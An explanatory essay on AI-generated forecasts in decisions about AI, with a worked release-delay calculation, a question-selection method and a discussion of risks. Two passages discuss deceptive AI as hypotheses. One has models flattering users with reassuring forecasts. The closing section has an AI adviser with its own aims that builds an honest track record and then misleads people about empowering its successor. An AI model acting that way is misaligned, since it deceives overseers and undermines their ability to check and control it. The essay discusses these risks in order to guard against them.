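Public examples of a government, funder or AI company using forecasts made by AI to decide something about AI are hard to find. The closest cases rely on people instead. Google DeepMind had superforecasters predict the risks of one of its models, which Astral Codex Ten cites as the kind of exercise rare enough to make the news. The UK's Government Office for Science has developed five scenarios for the future of AI so that officials can test policies against them (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). This shows interest in foresight about AI, but a scenario describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

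Cost is no longer the main obstacle to using forecasts in decisions. FutureSearch's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters could have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that politicians will pay attention, because they already adopt policies that no serious expert supports. He thinks a long run of good predictions might gradually change this. In November, he suggested starting with people who work on AI safety, who take forecasts more seriously and could quickly use them in policy work and grantmaking. That would require AI systems to get better at forecasting developments in AI.

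Forethought points out that for an organisation to adopt a tool, the tool must serve the interests of someone there who will stake their reputation on it. A forecast that a product is dangerous may help the company but not the manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Finnveden suggests that people will invest more readily in a forecasting method before they know its results, because they expect it to support what they already believe. A company could therefore agree on the method, and on which forecast would stop a launch, long before the launch date.

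The laboratory experiment gives some idea of how much people with no product to defend change their minds in response to evidence. When Parry and colleagues resurveyed 65 of the forecasters after the results, 26 had lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 had left it unchanged and 9 had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

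Timing may be a bigger problem than persuasion. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises work by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argue that AI tools could help humanity prepare "if they're available in time". Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that one organisation can often speed up the development of a useful tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require everyone's agreement.

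Forecasting tools already exist, but they lack a long track record on the questions that matter most. Checking forecasts for the coming year takes a year, however fast the models improve. If AI research accelerates sharply, the crucial decisions could come before anyone has checked the advice. Forethought therefore recommends building a track record now, even for tools that aren't yet good enough to attract many users. Finnveden worries that AI companies will use their best systems almost entirely for technical research, so he wants to show both the companies and governments early on what AI advice can do.

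### An example: delaying a release

Suppose a company has built the first model that would enable half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The company can release the model now or wait six months. By then the model will have protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and a new law will require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave forecasts for almost exactly these conditions. The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3% as a baseline, 1.25% if AI had this ability, and 0.4% if AI had it but both safeguards were in place. After six months, the risk is 0.4% a year whichever option the company chooses. The difference lies in the six months before that, when waiting would lower the risk by

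(1.25% − 0.3%) / 2 = 0.475 percentage points.

The company also needs to forecast what its rivals will do. If there is a 40% chance that a rival will release an equally capable model without safeguards anyway, waiting prevents only 60% of the added risk, or 0.285 points.

Suppose the decision-makers value avoiding an epidemic at $1 trillion and think that waiting would cost the company and its customers $2 billion. They should wait if it lowers the risk by more than

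$2 billion / $1 trillion = 0.2 percentage points.

The benefit of waiting is 0.285 points, so they should wait. If the chance of a rival's release rose from 40% to 60%, the benefit would fall to 0.19 points, and they should release. The choice changes at about 58%. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a rival's release fairly well, because companies release models often and forecasters learn within months whether they were right.

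The epidemic forecast is much harder to rely on. With the rival's chance at 40%, the choice would change if the epidemic forecast fell from 1.25% to below about 0.97%. By the earlier calculation, telling those two probabilities apart would take about 25,000 independent yearly forecasts, a record no human or AI forecaster will ever have. Experts also disagree by far more than that difference. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

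Using that survey's estimate could even reverse the decision. Its forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.7%, instead of 0.3%, if a future trial found that language models raised novices' success at the laboratory tasks from 5% to 25%. With 0.7% in place of 1.25%, waiting would lower the risk by only 0.12 points. The two surveys covered different abilities, so they don't contradict each other, but the company would have to judge which ability its model has. It could test that directly, and the result might be more useful than another forecast about epidemics.

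The $1 trillion figure depends on how people value lives and whose losses the company counts, so a forecast can't settle it. A company that bore only a tenth of the harm from an epidemic, but the whole cost of waiting, would wait only if doing so reduced the chance of an epidemic by at least 2 percentage points. It would therefore release the model under any of these forecasts. A law that made such a company liable for the harm would change its decision more than better advice would.

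### Finding informative questions

In the example, the chance of a rival's release was worth forecasting because a realistic change in it would alter the decision. Knowing which questions to ask is harder for AI risk in general. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding them, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

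A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. One simple measure is the expected squared change, which is also how much the answer would improve the expected Brier score. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%. Event A has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 40%. Event B has a 40% chance and would raise it only to 16%, while its absence would lower it to 6%. The expected squared changes are

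A: 0.01 × 0.30² + 0.99 × 0.003² ≈ 0.0009

B: 0.40 × 0.06² + 0.60 × 0.04² = 0.0024.

B is more than twice as informative as A, even though A would be far more shocking. McCaslin and colleagues applied the same principle and expressed each result as a percentage of the most information a question could provide.

| Question | Source | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths and the response be ineffectual? | Interviews | 6.34% |
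| Will AI systems take basic rights or access from many people in a country? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will a major effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Forecasting platform | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass a strict Turing test by the date of a famous bet? | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The interview questions were also more often about alignment and concrete harms. The superforecasters learned most from questions about harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether AI was aligned. However, the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

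Answering even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty in place. A "yes" would also come only after many people had died, so an earlier but less informative sign might be more useful to someone who had to decide in time. The scores are also based on what people say they would believe, and the researchers can't compare this with what people actually come to believe until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

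The method took more than 20 interviews and a lot of drafting. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of this work. An AI system could draft hundreds of questions for a decision such as the release, estimate how much each answer would matter, and leave people to examine the top few. The system would need to be good at conditional forecasting, which remains a weak point for AI. In November, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute expected to have a better measure of this ability within a few months.

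### Flattery and influence from developers

Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like answers that agree with them. A chief executive who hopes to launch next week might therefore get a more reassuring forecast than a worried regulator who asks about the same model. A developer also has a commercial reason to train away warnings about its own products. The proposal about trustworthy advisers itself lists both dangers.

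Training on outcomes discourages flattering forecasts on questions whose answers become known, because a forecast that proves wrong gets a bad score. It can't do this for questions about 2100 or about policies that nobody tried. For those, Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators ask pairs of questions that differ only in whose interests are at stake. They could describe the same model and safety results twice, once as the developer's own and once as a rival's, and check whether the AI adviser recommends a delay in both cases. He also suggests that organisations with different politics train or check their own systems and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would be evidence against deliberate bias, but weaker evidence against mistakes that come from shared training data.

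A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. In the release example, a forecast could cause a release without any bad intent. If two rivals use the same tool and each sees a 60% chance that the other will release, both will release, and the forecast will appear to have been too low. A forecast of 40% would have led both to wait.

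### Over-trust and misuse

Leaders who do listen to AI tools may trust them too much. A single figure of 1.25%, for example, looks more reliable than it is when experts' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. Forethought recommends publishing where the tools do well and badly, and building them to warn users about questions on which their record is weak.

Harford adds that people lose something when they are simply given a number. Scenario exercises make experts and decision-makers think a problem through together, and Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An official who only reads an AI's forecast gets neither benefit. Officials could write down their own forecast before reading the AI's, then discuss the difference. This would also show how much weight they give the AI's advice.

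Better foresight would also help people with bad aims. Forethought warns that its proposed tools could help someone plan a power grab, and that wealthy users could buy more accurate forecasts if accuracy keeps rising with computing power. Better judgment could also help a company choose more productive AI experiments. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm if many people had them, but it describes this as a judgment call to revisit. Finnveden also wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, so that they can check each other. Sharing the tools widely limits any one group's advantage, but it also gives them to more people who might misuse them.

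The hardest case is an AI adviser with aims of its own. It could forecast elections and prices honestly for years, get an excellent Brier score, and then mislead people about whether to give its successor more freedom. Its record wouldn't reveal this, because it would contain no comparable question. Finnveden therefore cares less about how much knowledge an AI has than about how much of it developers can extract and use. He favours research on breaking arguments into steps that people can spot-check, and on detecting when a model has information it doesn't report. Until such methods work, decision-makers have good reason to want evidence they can check independently, such as a laboratory trial, before they follow the adviser's advice on how much power to give AI.
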